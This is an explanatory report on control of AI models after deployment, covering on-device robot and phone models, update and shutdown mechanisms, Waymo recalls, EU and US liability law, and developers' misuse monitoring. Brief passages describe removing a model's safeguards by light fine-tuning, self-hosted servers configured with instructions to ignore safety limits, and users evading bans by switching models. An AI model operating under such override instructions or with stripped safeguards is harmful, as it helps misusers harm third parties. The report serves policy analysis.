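The American company Figure runs both a large model and a small, faster one on its humanoid robots. Figure's *Helix* describes its first such system, from February 2025. A model with 7 billion weights interpreted images and commands 7 to 9 times a second, and one with 80 million weights controlled the upper body 200 times a second. The large model wrote its latest output to shared memory, where the small one could read it without waiting. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, from January 2026, describes an additional network with 10 million weights, which handles balance and runs 1,000 times a second.

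Google DeepMind ran the larger model of its 2025 robot system in the cloud. According to *Gemini Robotics* (2025), that model responded in under 160 milliseconds, and a small model on the robot turned the responses into movements. The whole process took about 250 milliseconds. The robot still made 50 movements a second because each response covered several of them, but each new batch was based on a camera image taken about a dozen movements earlier.

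A system like this can fail badly on a slow network. In *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) added artificial delay to a real robot arm that was picking up and placing objects. An existing method, VLASH, succeeded in 90% to 100% of trials without the added delay, and in none with an extra 1,000 milliseconds. Their own method still succeeded in 70% to 80% of trials with that delay.

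They had trained the cloud model on both current and outdated images, with the same correct movement as the target. This taught it to send information that stays true for a while, such as which object to pick up. A small model on the robot worked out the exact movement from its live camera. The real-robot test had only ten trials per condition, but simulations showed a similar gap. With delays of up to 40 steps, the new method succeeded in 64% to 78% of simulated trials, depending on the type of task, while VLASH succeeded in at most 6%.

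This design would suit a developer that wants its large model to stay on its own servers. The developer could see the requests, refuse some tasks and withdraw the large model, while the robot kept enough software to take a safe action by itself. A factory could also put the large model on a server in the same building. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) attributes this proposal to earlier researchers. A supplier might be able to seal such a server the way Google seals its Gemini appliance.

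Google now offers both arrangements. Parada (2026) announced three models in July in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. Gemini Robotics ER 2 plans tasks lasting several minutes, and outside developers can use it through Google's hosted service. Google built it on Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026). The other two models produce movements and are available only to early-access partners. One, On-Device 2, can run on a robot with no connection. Google hasn't published its size or control rate.

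Offline use leaves a gap in the safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) recommends pairing the model with a planning model that can judge whether a task is dangerous. One such planner, ER 2, can also stop a robot when someone comes too close. But a robot without a connection can't reach a planner on Google's servers. It would need another planner on board or have to rely on the other protections Google recommends, such as collision-avoidance software and hardware safety mechanisms.

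### Who holds the six powers?

Contracts between device makers and model developers are mostly private, so some entries in this table are inferences from how the products work.

| Machine | See use | Block uses | Update | Retrain | Stop | Prevent copying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo driverless taxi | Waymo | Waymo | Waymo | Waymo | Waymo | Waymo |
| Figure humanoid | Figure, probably also the owner | Figure | Figure | Figure | Owner; Figure when connected | Figure |
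| Another company's robot with Google's On-Device 2 | Robot maker or owner | Robot maker | Google supplies, robot maker installs | Google; robot maker for its own robot | Owner; robot maker when connected | Google, by choosing its partners |
| iPhone with Apple's model | Owner | Apple; app makers | Apple, if the owner accepts | Apple; app makers through adapters | Owner | Apple |
| Android phone with Gemini Nano | Owner | Google; app makers | Google | Google | Owner | Google |

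Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, holds all six powers because it develops the driving software and owns and runs the cars. A company that only develops the model has much less control. For example, Figure built the first Helix on another developer's open-weight model, and that developer had no technical control over Figure's robots.

Figure no longer starts from outside weights. It trained Helix 2.5 from scratch on its own recordings of human behaviour, according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026). In 30 homes where the company had collected no data, the robot completed 56% of its tasks, compared with 9% for the same design without that training. Figure already controlled the running copies, and it now also makes the training choices it used to inherit.

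Google lets its robotics partners do some retraining of On-Device 2. They can adapt it to a new robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. In Google's test on one unfamiliar robot, the success rate rose from 24% to 76% as the amount of data increased, while the previous version reached 33%. A partner that can adapt the model this way needs little further help from Google, so Google's choice of partners matters a lot.

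Phones rarely need an answer in milliseconds, but their models have to be small for other reasons, such as memory and battery life. Apple's 2025 technical report describes a phone model with about 3 billion weights at 2 bits each, which takes up about 0.75 GB. The larger of Google's original Gemini Nano models had 3.25 billion weights at 4 bits, or about 1.6 GB.

A phone's maker doesn't always control the model on it. On Android, Google delivers Gemini Nano through a system service called AICore, so a Samsung phone can run a model that Samsung neither trained nor updates. Google has had less success preventing copying. In 2024, people extracted a version of Gemini Nano from the Chrome browser and posted its weights online. A file is hard to keep secret once it is on so many devices, although anyone who copies it gets a much weaker model than the hosted Gemini.

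### Stopping a machine that is moving

A developer can stop a chatbot mid-sentence without hurting anyone, but cutting the power to a walking humanoid may make it fall on someone, and stopping a car in a motorway lane may cause a crash.

Even a planned stop can go wrong. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about 6 metres while trying to pull over. A machine therefore needs a way to stop that suits its situation and works without a connection. Remote stopping is safer when it prevents the next trip instead of interrupting the current one.

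Remote help also has limits. When a power cut in December 2025 put out traffic lights in San Francisco, many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo said a surge of requests from the cars for human confirmation had delayed the answers. The cars could drive without a server, but they still relied on remote staff in uncertain situations.

### How over-the-air updates work

Details differ between manufacturers, but an over-the-air update usually follows these steps.

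1. The manufacturer tests the new software and signs it with a secret key.
2. The device downloads the software into spare storage while the old version keeps running.
3. The device checks the signature and rejects anything the manufacturer didn't sign.
4. When the machine is parked or idle, it restarts with the new version. If that fails, it can go back to the old one.

The signature gives the manufacturer most of its control. The company that trained the model may have a better version, and the owner may want it, but neither can install it without the manufacturer's key unless they break the device's security.

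### The Waymo school bus recall

In 2025, Waymo used an over-the-air update to fix a fault in how its cars behaved around school buses. Waymo described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. A software release dated August 20 had changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that release, a car that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as being in the bus's way and drive on before the bus had folded in its stop sign.

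Waymo installed that release widely in mid-September, and the first known case occurred on September 22. According to NHTSA, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week that autumn. So they may have driven around 15 million miles with the fault before they began to receive the fix.

NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. On October 30 Waymo decided to send out a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and it updated all 3,067 cars between November 5 and 17. It filed the recall more than three weeks later, on December 10. NHTSA didn't have to approve the software before Waymo installed it. US law required Waymo to report the defect and repair it for free, but Waymo didn't have to notify any owners because it owned every car.

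The update probably did not solve the whole problem. A camera filmed a Waymo car passing a school bus in Austin on December 19, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*. The city's school bus cameras had recorded at least 22 such cases that school year, including those before the update.

Another incident, on January 12, 2026, had a different cause, because a remote worker's mistake set the car moving. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a car that correctly stopped for a bus in Austin. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles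 also passed it. Better software might have recognised the bus without the worker's help.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. The agency said "a majority of incidents" came after the date of the fix, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and citations count only the cases that authorities acted on.

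Waymo can also restrict its cars before it has a fix. On April 20, 2026, an empty car detected deep water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather controls to keep its cars away from faster roads when those roads were likely to flood. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists 3,791 affected vehicles. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report on May 6. According to NHTSA, Waymo also restricted freeway driving in another recall that year, after finding that its cars might enter closed construction zones.

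A manufacturer has less power over cars it has sold. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the United States to strengthen Autopilot's checks that drivers were paying attention. It sent the fix over the air, but after further crashes NHTSA opened an inquiry into the fix in April 2024. The regulator noted that owners had to opt in to part of the fix and could easily reverse it.

### Machines that rarely connect

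Some machines work for weeks out of contact, at sea, underground or on farms without mobile coverage. Their makers receive logs late and may have to send a technician to install each update.

A maker could require the model's permission to run to be renewed regularly, as a developer can with a sealed server. But suppose an underwater survey robot spends up to 60 days at sea. Each permission has to last longer than that, or the robot could shut down during a normal trip. If the maker wants to stop the model just after the robot leaves, it may have to wait two months. Shorter permissions would give the maker more control but make the robot less dependable.

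When permission runs out, the robot still needs enough software to return to the surface or reach a safe place, so some part of the system has to keep working without the maker's approval.

### When support ends

Whether a device keeps working after its manufacturer stops supporting it depends on where its model runs. In December 2024 Embodied, the American maker of a $799 children's robot called Moxie, was running out of money. It warned owners that the robots would stop working because their conversations depended on a language model in the cloud. It later released software that let owners with enough technical skill run a replacement server.

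A robot with all its models on board could have kept talking, but nobody would have fixed its faults. Unfixed faults may become common because machines last much longer than AI models stay current. The average car on US roads is more than 12 years old, while Anthropic usually promises to keep a hosted model available for only about a year. A robot bought today could still be running a 2026 model in the late 2030s.

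A machine can also stop receiving updates while its maker is still in business. When American mobile companies shut down their 3G networks in 2022, some older cars lost their connection. Owners could keep driving them, but the manufacturers could no longer reach the cars over the air.

If the maker goes bankrupt and nobody takes over its signing key, the machine will reject software repairs as unauthorised. An owner might find a programmer who can fix the model and still be unable to install the repaired version. Putting the key in escrow would solve this, but anyone who stole it could send harmful software to every machine that accepts that key.

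### Weapons

Some drones in the war in Ukraine use an on-board model to steer the last few hundred metres to a target after jamming cuts the pilot's connection. At 30 metres a second, a drone covers 300 metres in 10 seconds. The model's developer receives no requests during that time, so it cannot refuse any.

The developer may not learn anything afterwards either, because a drone that explodes usually destroys its logs. It therefore has to act before delivery. It can train the model to refuse such tasks, or it can decline to supply a copy that can run on a drone, as OpenAI's cloud-only agreement with the Department of War provides. Training gives weaker protection if the customer has the weights and can retrain the model.

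## Who is responsible in law for a copy the developer cannot reach?

A developer that can't reach a copy can't correct or stop it, but someone the copy harms may still want compensation from the developer. Lawmakers tend to give duties to whoever can carry them out, which works well while the developer hosts the model. Once a copy has left the developer's servers, some duties stay with the developer, some pass to the customer, and a few seem to belong to nobody.

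### Software as a product in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, applies to products marketed from December 9, 2026. Member states must write it into their own laws by that date. A 1985 directive still governs products marketed earlier.

Under the new rules, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Software now expressly counts as a product, and an explanatory recital treats AI developers as manufacturers (DataGuidance, *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal*). Only individuals can claim, mainly for death, injury and damage to their private property or data, so a bank that loses money because of a model's bad answer has to rely on its contract.

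The maker of an ordinary product can defend itself by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. But a software maker can't use this defence if the defect comes from its software, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, and that software or update was within its control. A maker has control if it can supply updates, directly or through another company, or if it authorises or consents to a modification. A developer that hosts its model, or can update a sealed appliance, therefore stays responsible for defects that appear later.

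The rule is harder to apply to a customer-held copy, because the developer can send new weights but can't install them. The definition of control mentions only the ability to "supply" updates, which the developer has for any customer it knows. But the recitals exclude liability for a missing security update when installation is beyond the maker's control, as when an owner doesn't install an update it was offered. So the developer probably has to offer the update to avoid liability, but isn't responsible if the customer refuses it.

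The directive exempts free and open-source software if its maker develops or supplies it outside any commercial activity. A hobbyist's model would qualify. It is less clear whether OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would, since the directive also covers products that a business gives away as part of its commercial activity.

### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates companies' conduct but doesn't compensate victims. Under the Act's definitions, as quoted by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, a provider develops a system or model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name, while a deployer uses a system under its own authority. An insurer that runs a licensed model on its own servers is a deployer, and the developer is still the model's provider.

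The European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*. This power took effect on August 2, 2026. If the provider doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A provider could withdraw a hosted model within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. If a customer holds the copy, the Commission would be addressing a company that can't switch it off. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3* gives the Act's definition of recalling an AI system, which is any measure "aiming to achieve" its return, its removal from service or the disabling of its use. A provider could arguably meet that definition by telling customers to stop using the model and taking down the download page, even if every customer ignored the instruction. But the definition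 concerns AI systems, which are products built around a model, and whether it also applies to the model itself is uncertain.

National authorities have more direct power over systems because they can order the company that uses a dangerous one to correct it or take it out of service, but they first have to know that the company has it.

### When does retraining make a customer a provider?

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the AI Act itself doesn't settle who is responsible for a model after a customer fine-tunes it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a customer becomes the provider of a new model if it retrains the model with more than a third of the computation used in the original training.

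If a customer does not know the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with "systemic risk" (the Act's category for the most capable models) and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*.

Few customers will come near the threshold. Training takes computing roughly in proportion to the number of weights times the amount of text. When a customer retrains all the weights of the same model, the number of weights cancels out, and only the amounts of text matter. Suppose the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), and a hospital retrains it on 20 million patient notes of 1,000 tokens each. That is 20 billion tokens, so the hospital uses

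20 billion / 15 trillion = 0.13%

of the original computing. It would have to go through all its notes 250 times to reach a third.

The threshold is therefore a poor guide to danger. Guo and colleagues made a Llama model answer most harmful requests by training it on 100 harmless examples. A customer could remove a model's safeguards entirely without becoming its provider.

A customer that does cross the threshold has to document only its own changes, as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains. But if the model has systemic risk, the customer takes on all the duties for that category, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The guidelines don't bind the courts, which could set a different threshold.

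A separate rule covers high-risk AI systems, such as some used in medicine and hiring. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes the provider of such a system if it rebrands the system, substantially modifies it, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. This can happen with little or no retraining.

However, an EU law that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for standalone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into products. The think tank CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) noted in June that EU officials were still writing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification.

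### State laws in the United States

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. Its sponsor limited this duty to copies the developer controlled, after supporters of open models objected that developers could not shut down copies on other people's computers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

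California's later law, SB 53, has no shutdown duty. It has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. The three laws share a framework of safety plans, transparency reports and incident reporting, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with a federal draft.

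SB 53 and the RAISE Act affect customer-held copies mainly through the developer's duties before and at release. The developer must also report serious incidents afterwards, but it may never hear about one on a copy it can't see. Both laws put these duties on companies that develop models, so a hospital that retrains a licensed copy would probably have none of them. The state laws cap fines at $1 million to $3 million, a small amount for a leading developer, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*.

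### Federal bills

Congress hasn't passed any of the main federal proposals. Three House members released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, 2026, and one of them, Don Beyer, said they were still seeking comments on the text (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft that followed would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

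That rule depends on who made the model, not on who controls it, so it could cover copies held by customers. Its scope would depend largely on whether a copy still counts as the developer's model after a customer has retrained it. Most of the bill's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed.

Like SB 1047, the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to stop their systems. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If a company offers a system to others, the system must also have earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year to be covered. If developers had to be able to stop copies held by customers too, they could probably comply only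 by sealing the weights or not handing them over.

The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability to AI systems. According to the bill text on congress.wiki, a claimant would usually have to prove that the developer could have reduced a foreseeable risk with a reasonable alternative design "at the time of sale or distribution". Another bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

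| Bill | Main power or duty | Does it reach customer-held copies? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE AI Act | Developer liability for models' unintended actions | Possibly, even without control |
| AI LEAD Act | Product liability | Yes, for the design at the time of distribution |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ability to shut systems down | Unclear |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Liability for hacking by AI agents | Probably, through the operator |
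| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Only by preventing the release |
| FRONTIER Act | Emergency orders against dangerous models | Unclear; the developer couldn't carry out an order to stop such a copy |

Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Rep. Lori Trahan was still rewriting the FRONTIER Act in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

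### A hospital that retrains its copy

Suppose a hospital licenses a model in January 2027 to suggest doses of medicine, and holds the weights on its own servers. It retrains the model on its patient records. That summer the developer offers a new version, but the hospital declines it because testing would take three months. In October the model suggests ten times the correct dose for a child. A doctor follows the advice and the child is injured.

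If this happens in the EU, the developer's liability depends on where the fault came from.

**The original weights already had the fault.** The developer is liable if the fault made the model defective. The hospital might have prevented the injury by accepting the new version, but under the directive, someone else's act or omission doesn't reduce what the developer owes the family. The licence can't limit the family's claim either. The developer may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital.

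**The retraining caused the fault.** Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control, and then markets it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. The developer will argue that the hospital did this by retraining the model. But where safety rules set no other test, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product in a way the maker didn't foresee in its risk assessment and also creates or increases a danger. A developer that sells weights for customers to retrain has presumably foreseen retraining.

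If the licence authorises the retraining, the modification may count as within the developer's control. The developer would then remain responsible for the result, even if it thought it was handing that responsibility over. The recitals suggest that making a modification technically possible isn't the same as consenting to it. Giving the hospital readable weights therefore probably doesn't amount to consent, but a clause that expressly permits retraining on patient records might.

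**The model became unsafe after delivery.** Perhaps doctors learned in the spring that the usual dose was dangerous for children, and the developer accounted for this in the new version. The developer offered the update, so it probably isn't liable for the hospital's refusal to install it. The family also can't prove that the old version was defective just by showing that a better one existed.

The hospital's own position under the directive is uncertain. The EU's Court of Justice decided two relevant cases under the 1985 rules. In *Veedfald* (2001), a Danish public hospital had made a fluid that ruined a donated kidney, and the court held that product liability could apply even though the patient paid nothing. In *Dutrueux* (2011), a French hospital had burned a patient with a faulty heated mattress. The court held that the directive didn't cover a hospital that only used someone else's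 product, so national law decided its liability. A hospital that retrains a model falls somewhere between making a product and only using one. The family can also sue the hospital for medical negligence under national law.

The AI Act adds little in 2027. The hospital's retraining is far below the threshold for becoming a provider of the model. Its dosing system may well be high-risk, but if the system counts as a medical device, most of the duties for high-risk systems start in August 2028. After that, a breach of those duties could help the family indirectly, because under the directive a court presumes that a product is defective if it violates safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

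It may be hard to tell which explanation is true. The family can ask a court to make the hospital and the developer disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or its causal link to the injury, as long as the family shows that the defect or link is likely. An expert could also run the child's record through the original and retrained versions many times and compare how often each gives the wrong dose. That works only if the hospital has kept its logs and both sets of weights.

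In the United States, the family would mainly rely on state law. It could sue the hospital for negligence, and a court would ask whether a careful hospital would have tested the retrained model more thoroughly or accepted the new version. A claim against the developer would be less predictable. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, includes a finding that courts have reached inconsistent results when applying product liability to software and AI.

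Many states also follow a 1965 summary of American law under which a seller is strictly liable only if the product reaches the user "without substantial change". The developer's obvious defence is that the hospital's retraining was a substantial change. The family could answer that the original model would have made the same mistake, but showing this would again require comparing the two versions.

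SB 53 and the RAISE Act wouldn't compensate the family, and a single wrong dose would almost certainly not count as a critical incident. The AI LEAD Act would let the family sue the developer over the design it distributed, and the hospital could be liable as a developer if it had substantially modified the product. The hospital could also be held liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. That would matter to a hospital using a model from a Chinese company with no American assets. Under the SAFE AI draft, the family would first have to show that bad advice, which a doctor then followed, counts as an "action" by the model.

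### Does the law reward developers for giving up control?

If developers are responsible only for what they control, they can reduce their responsibility by controlling less. Suppose a developer has supplied a model to many hospitals. Faults present at delivery will cause €2 million of harm, and faults that appear later will cause €3 million. Updates would cost €1 million and prevent €2 million of the later harm.

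A developer that keeps control pays €2 million for the original faults, €1 million for the updates and €1 million for the later faults that remain, or €4 million in total. If it gives up every means of updating the copies, it pays only €2 million. The total harm rises from €3 million to €5 million, and patients or hospitals bear the extra cost. The developer therefore saves €2 million by making the updates impossible, even though they would prevent €2 million of harm at a cost of €1 million.

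If the developer were liable for all the harm in either case, giving up control would cost it €5 million, so it would keep the updates. This is roughly the argument for tying liability to the model's design. In its model bill, the Future of Life Institute reasons that developers have nearly exclusive access to the design choices, training data and test results that determine whether a model is reasonably safe. The organisation's strict liability proposal would also void contracts that force others to cover a frontier developer's liability. Otherwise the developer could pass the cost back to the hospital through the licence.

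Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, suggests dividing responsibility by tracing human choices through the model's objective, training, deployment, use and later care. The Brighter Side of News describes his framework in *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*. A developer that hands over the weights may no longer be able to provide later care, but it still chose the objective and did the original training.

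Full liability would have drawbacks too. A developer might stop offering its weights even to careful hospitals, because it can't foresee everything customers will do with them. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights and points out that Chinese labs are already the default source of such models worldwide. If American developers withdrew, some hospitals would probably switch to Chinese models, whose developers may be harder to sue. But a broad safe harbour would give developers even more reason to give up control.

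The objection is stronger against shutdown and update duties than against the EU directive as a whole. Under the directive, a developer remains liable for faults present at delivery, normally for ten years, and can't escape liability by withholding updates it could supply. A developer has most to gain by publishing weights for people it can't identify. A court might still treat the lack of any way to correct a model as a design defect, since the directive takes account of design and foreseeable use. The claimant would have to persuade the court that the public is entitled to expect a model that someone can fix.

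## Is it safer for the developer or the customer to hold control?

Anyone who can fix a model remotely can usually also change it or switch it off. A developer with that power can protect people from criminals and faulty models, but can also cut off a hospital that has done nothing wrong. How much safety this provides depends on how well developers use their control, and the best evidence of that is in their own reports about misuse.

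### What developers' monitoring has caught

Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It says it found them through automatic safeguards and its own investigators. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes some earlier cases. In one, a large extortion campaign used Claude, and in another, a criminal with basic coding skills sold AI-written ransomware.

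Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, shows that the company acted early in one case. A French advertising agency had used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles, and Anthropic removed the account before the sites had built a real audience. A social media company usually notices such a campaign only once the articles are circulating.

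In other cases the harm came before any intervention. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters hacking group stole a business customer's secret key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A lone hacker used stolen keys for a month and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, mostly connected with European politics. Weapons engineers in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket, then returned to Claude within hours to find out why it had failed. Anthropic banned them, but they had already built simulation tools that work without Claude. Anthropic also attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, which it accuses of copying Claude's reasoning to train its own models.

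Bans often don't last. In May 2026 Claude's filter blocked a request for help with research that could make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to a platform serving dozens of scientists in countries where Claude isn't available, and banned the accounts. The operator was back within days. The platform had hidden its users' requests behind a service with zero data retention, and used another company's model for questions that Claude would refuse.

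OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work, so one developer sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a propaganda group, probably Russian, that came back after a ban and used ChatGPT to write instructions for other companies' video models.

These reports show that monitoring stops some misuse, but they don't show what share it stops, because the companies choose which cases to publish and can't count the ones they missed. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic only after a tip from outside investigators.

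A case in Mali best shows the limits of a ban. A consultant used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance platform that covered about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic could stop helping the consultant, but the platform kept working because it ran on local models.

Developer control therefore protects people most when the user has no good substitute for the model. If an open model can do the same job, a ban may delay the user by only a few days. The most capable models are harder to replace, so monitoring them is more worthwhile.

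### Self-hosted models on the open internet

No developer watches the models that people run on their own machines. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked with the internet-scanning company Censys to count those that strangers could use. They searched for machines running Ollama, a free program for open-weight models. Ollama normally accepts requests only from its own machine, but changing one setting can open it to the whole internet.

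SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* found 175,108 such machines in 130 countries over 293 days. In January, The Hacker News (2026) reported that a little over 30% of them were in China.

The number of machines open at any one time was probably much lower. In the scans, 36% of the machines appeared only once, while about 23,000 that appeared persistently accounted for most of the observations. Home internet addresses also change, so the researchers may have counted some machines twice.

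An open machine lets strangers run a model at the machine owner's expense, without the account checks of a hosted service. Nearly half of the machines advertised tool calling, which lets a model run code or use other software. At least 201 had standard instructions for the model to ignore its safety limits.

But the survey provides little evidence about frontier models. The most common model size was 8 to 14 billion weights, and most copies used only 4 bits per weight so that they would fit on ordinary hardware. The researchers also did not measure harm. They recorded what the machines offered but not what strangers asked them to do, so their warnings about spam and phishing describe what criminals could do.

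The survey is also weak evidence against letting a bank or hospital have its own copy, because the scans would miss a machine behind a firewall. It is better evidence that nobody can correct careless owners as a group. The researchers couldn't classify the networks behind nearly a fifth of the machines, which makes it hard to know who to warn.

### Fewer places to steal from

Developer control also limits how many sites hold the weights. Suppose each site has a 0.5% chance each year that its weights will be stolen, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then about 2% with 4 sites (1 − 0.995^4) and about 39% with 100 sites (1 − 0.995^100).

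The 0.5% figure is invented, and real sites differ in risk. A developer's main data centre probably attracts better attackers than a bank's server room, and a sealed machine is harder to steal from than an ordinary server. But the number of sites matters because the developer can't take back the weights after even one theft. A customer who loses access to a model can switch to another, even if switching is expensive.

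### Losing access to a foreign model

The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 gave foreign customers a strong reason to want models that nobody abroad can switch off. European governments were already worried. Nine days earlier, the European Commission had proposed measures to reduce reliance on foreign chips, software and cloud services. *EU Unveils Sweeping Tech Sovereignty Push, Balancing Autonomy with Openness* (Jahangir, 2026) described them as the Commission's first comprehensive strategy for doing so. Europe imports more than 80% of its digital services, infrastructure and intellectual property, mostly from the United States, according to *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (Blancato, 2026).

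After the withdrawal, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said emergency measures must not discriminate against partners. Researchers quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* disagreed about what Europe should do. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubted that Europe could compete, and preferred that it secure access through contracts tied to data centre investment and backed by credible trade threats.

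Röttger is probably right about the cost of competing, since Europe lacks the data centres and electricity. But an ordinary contract with Anthropic wouldn't have kept Fable 5 running, because Anthropic had to obey its government. Europe would have to rely mainly on the trade threats to keep its access, and they might fail in a serious conflict, when it would need the models most.

A company could also download a Chinese model and run it locally. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* objects that this only replaces one dependency with another, but the two aren't equal, because China can't withdraw a copy already on a German company's server. The company would still depend on the Chinese developer for new versions, and the weights could contain hidden behaviour.

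Most European companies don't yet seem willing to give up performance for independence. Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's National Centre for Scientific Research, says in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* that most put adopting AI and staying competitive first. Their preference doesn't show that they have judged the risk correctly. A company gains from the better model every day, while a sudden withdrawal may never happen to it.

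### Can a supplier be a risk without meaning harm?

The US government made a similar argument about Anthropic, one of its suppliers. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Anthropic's case before the D.C. Circuit. According to Thayer's summary in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), the institute argued that a supplier that can withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology can create a risk without intending sabotage.

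At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer said Claude might contain restrictions that the government didn't know about. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that the government could choose not to buy the model if it didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The court later sided with the government. Judge Katsas wrote that the Department reasonably worried that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage" as expected, as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

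The argument is right that good intentions don't remove the danger, since a supplier acting on principle could still cause a missile defence system to stop working. But this is a weak reason to single out Anthropic, because a rival that promises to accept "any lawful use" would still be able to break that promise.

### Secrecy, testing and concentrated power

Anthropic's investigations also show why customers want secrecy. To find dangerous biology, its staff examined scientists' grant applications and progress reports, and shared some findings with governments. Anthropic says researchers sometimes reveal secrets in such documents, and that AI companies can learn about threats that governments can't see. That may help prevent an attack, but a foreign ministry or a drug company could reasonably decide not to let an American developer read its work.

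A host may also mishandle the data. Anthropic says the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed conversations with their own users into Claude to collect training data. Some of these conversations included names, email addresses and company information. A customer that runs a model on its own disconnected machine doesn't have to trust a host with its data.

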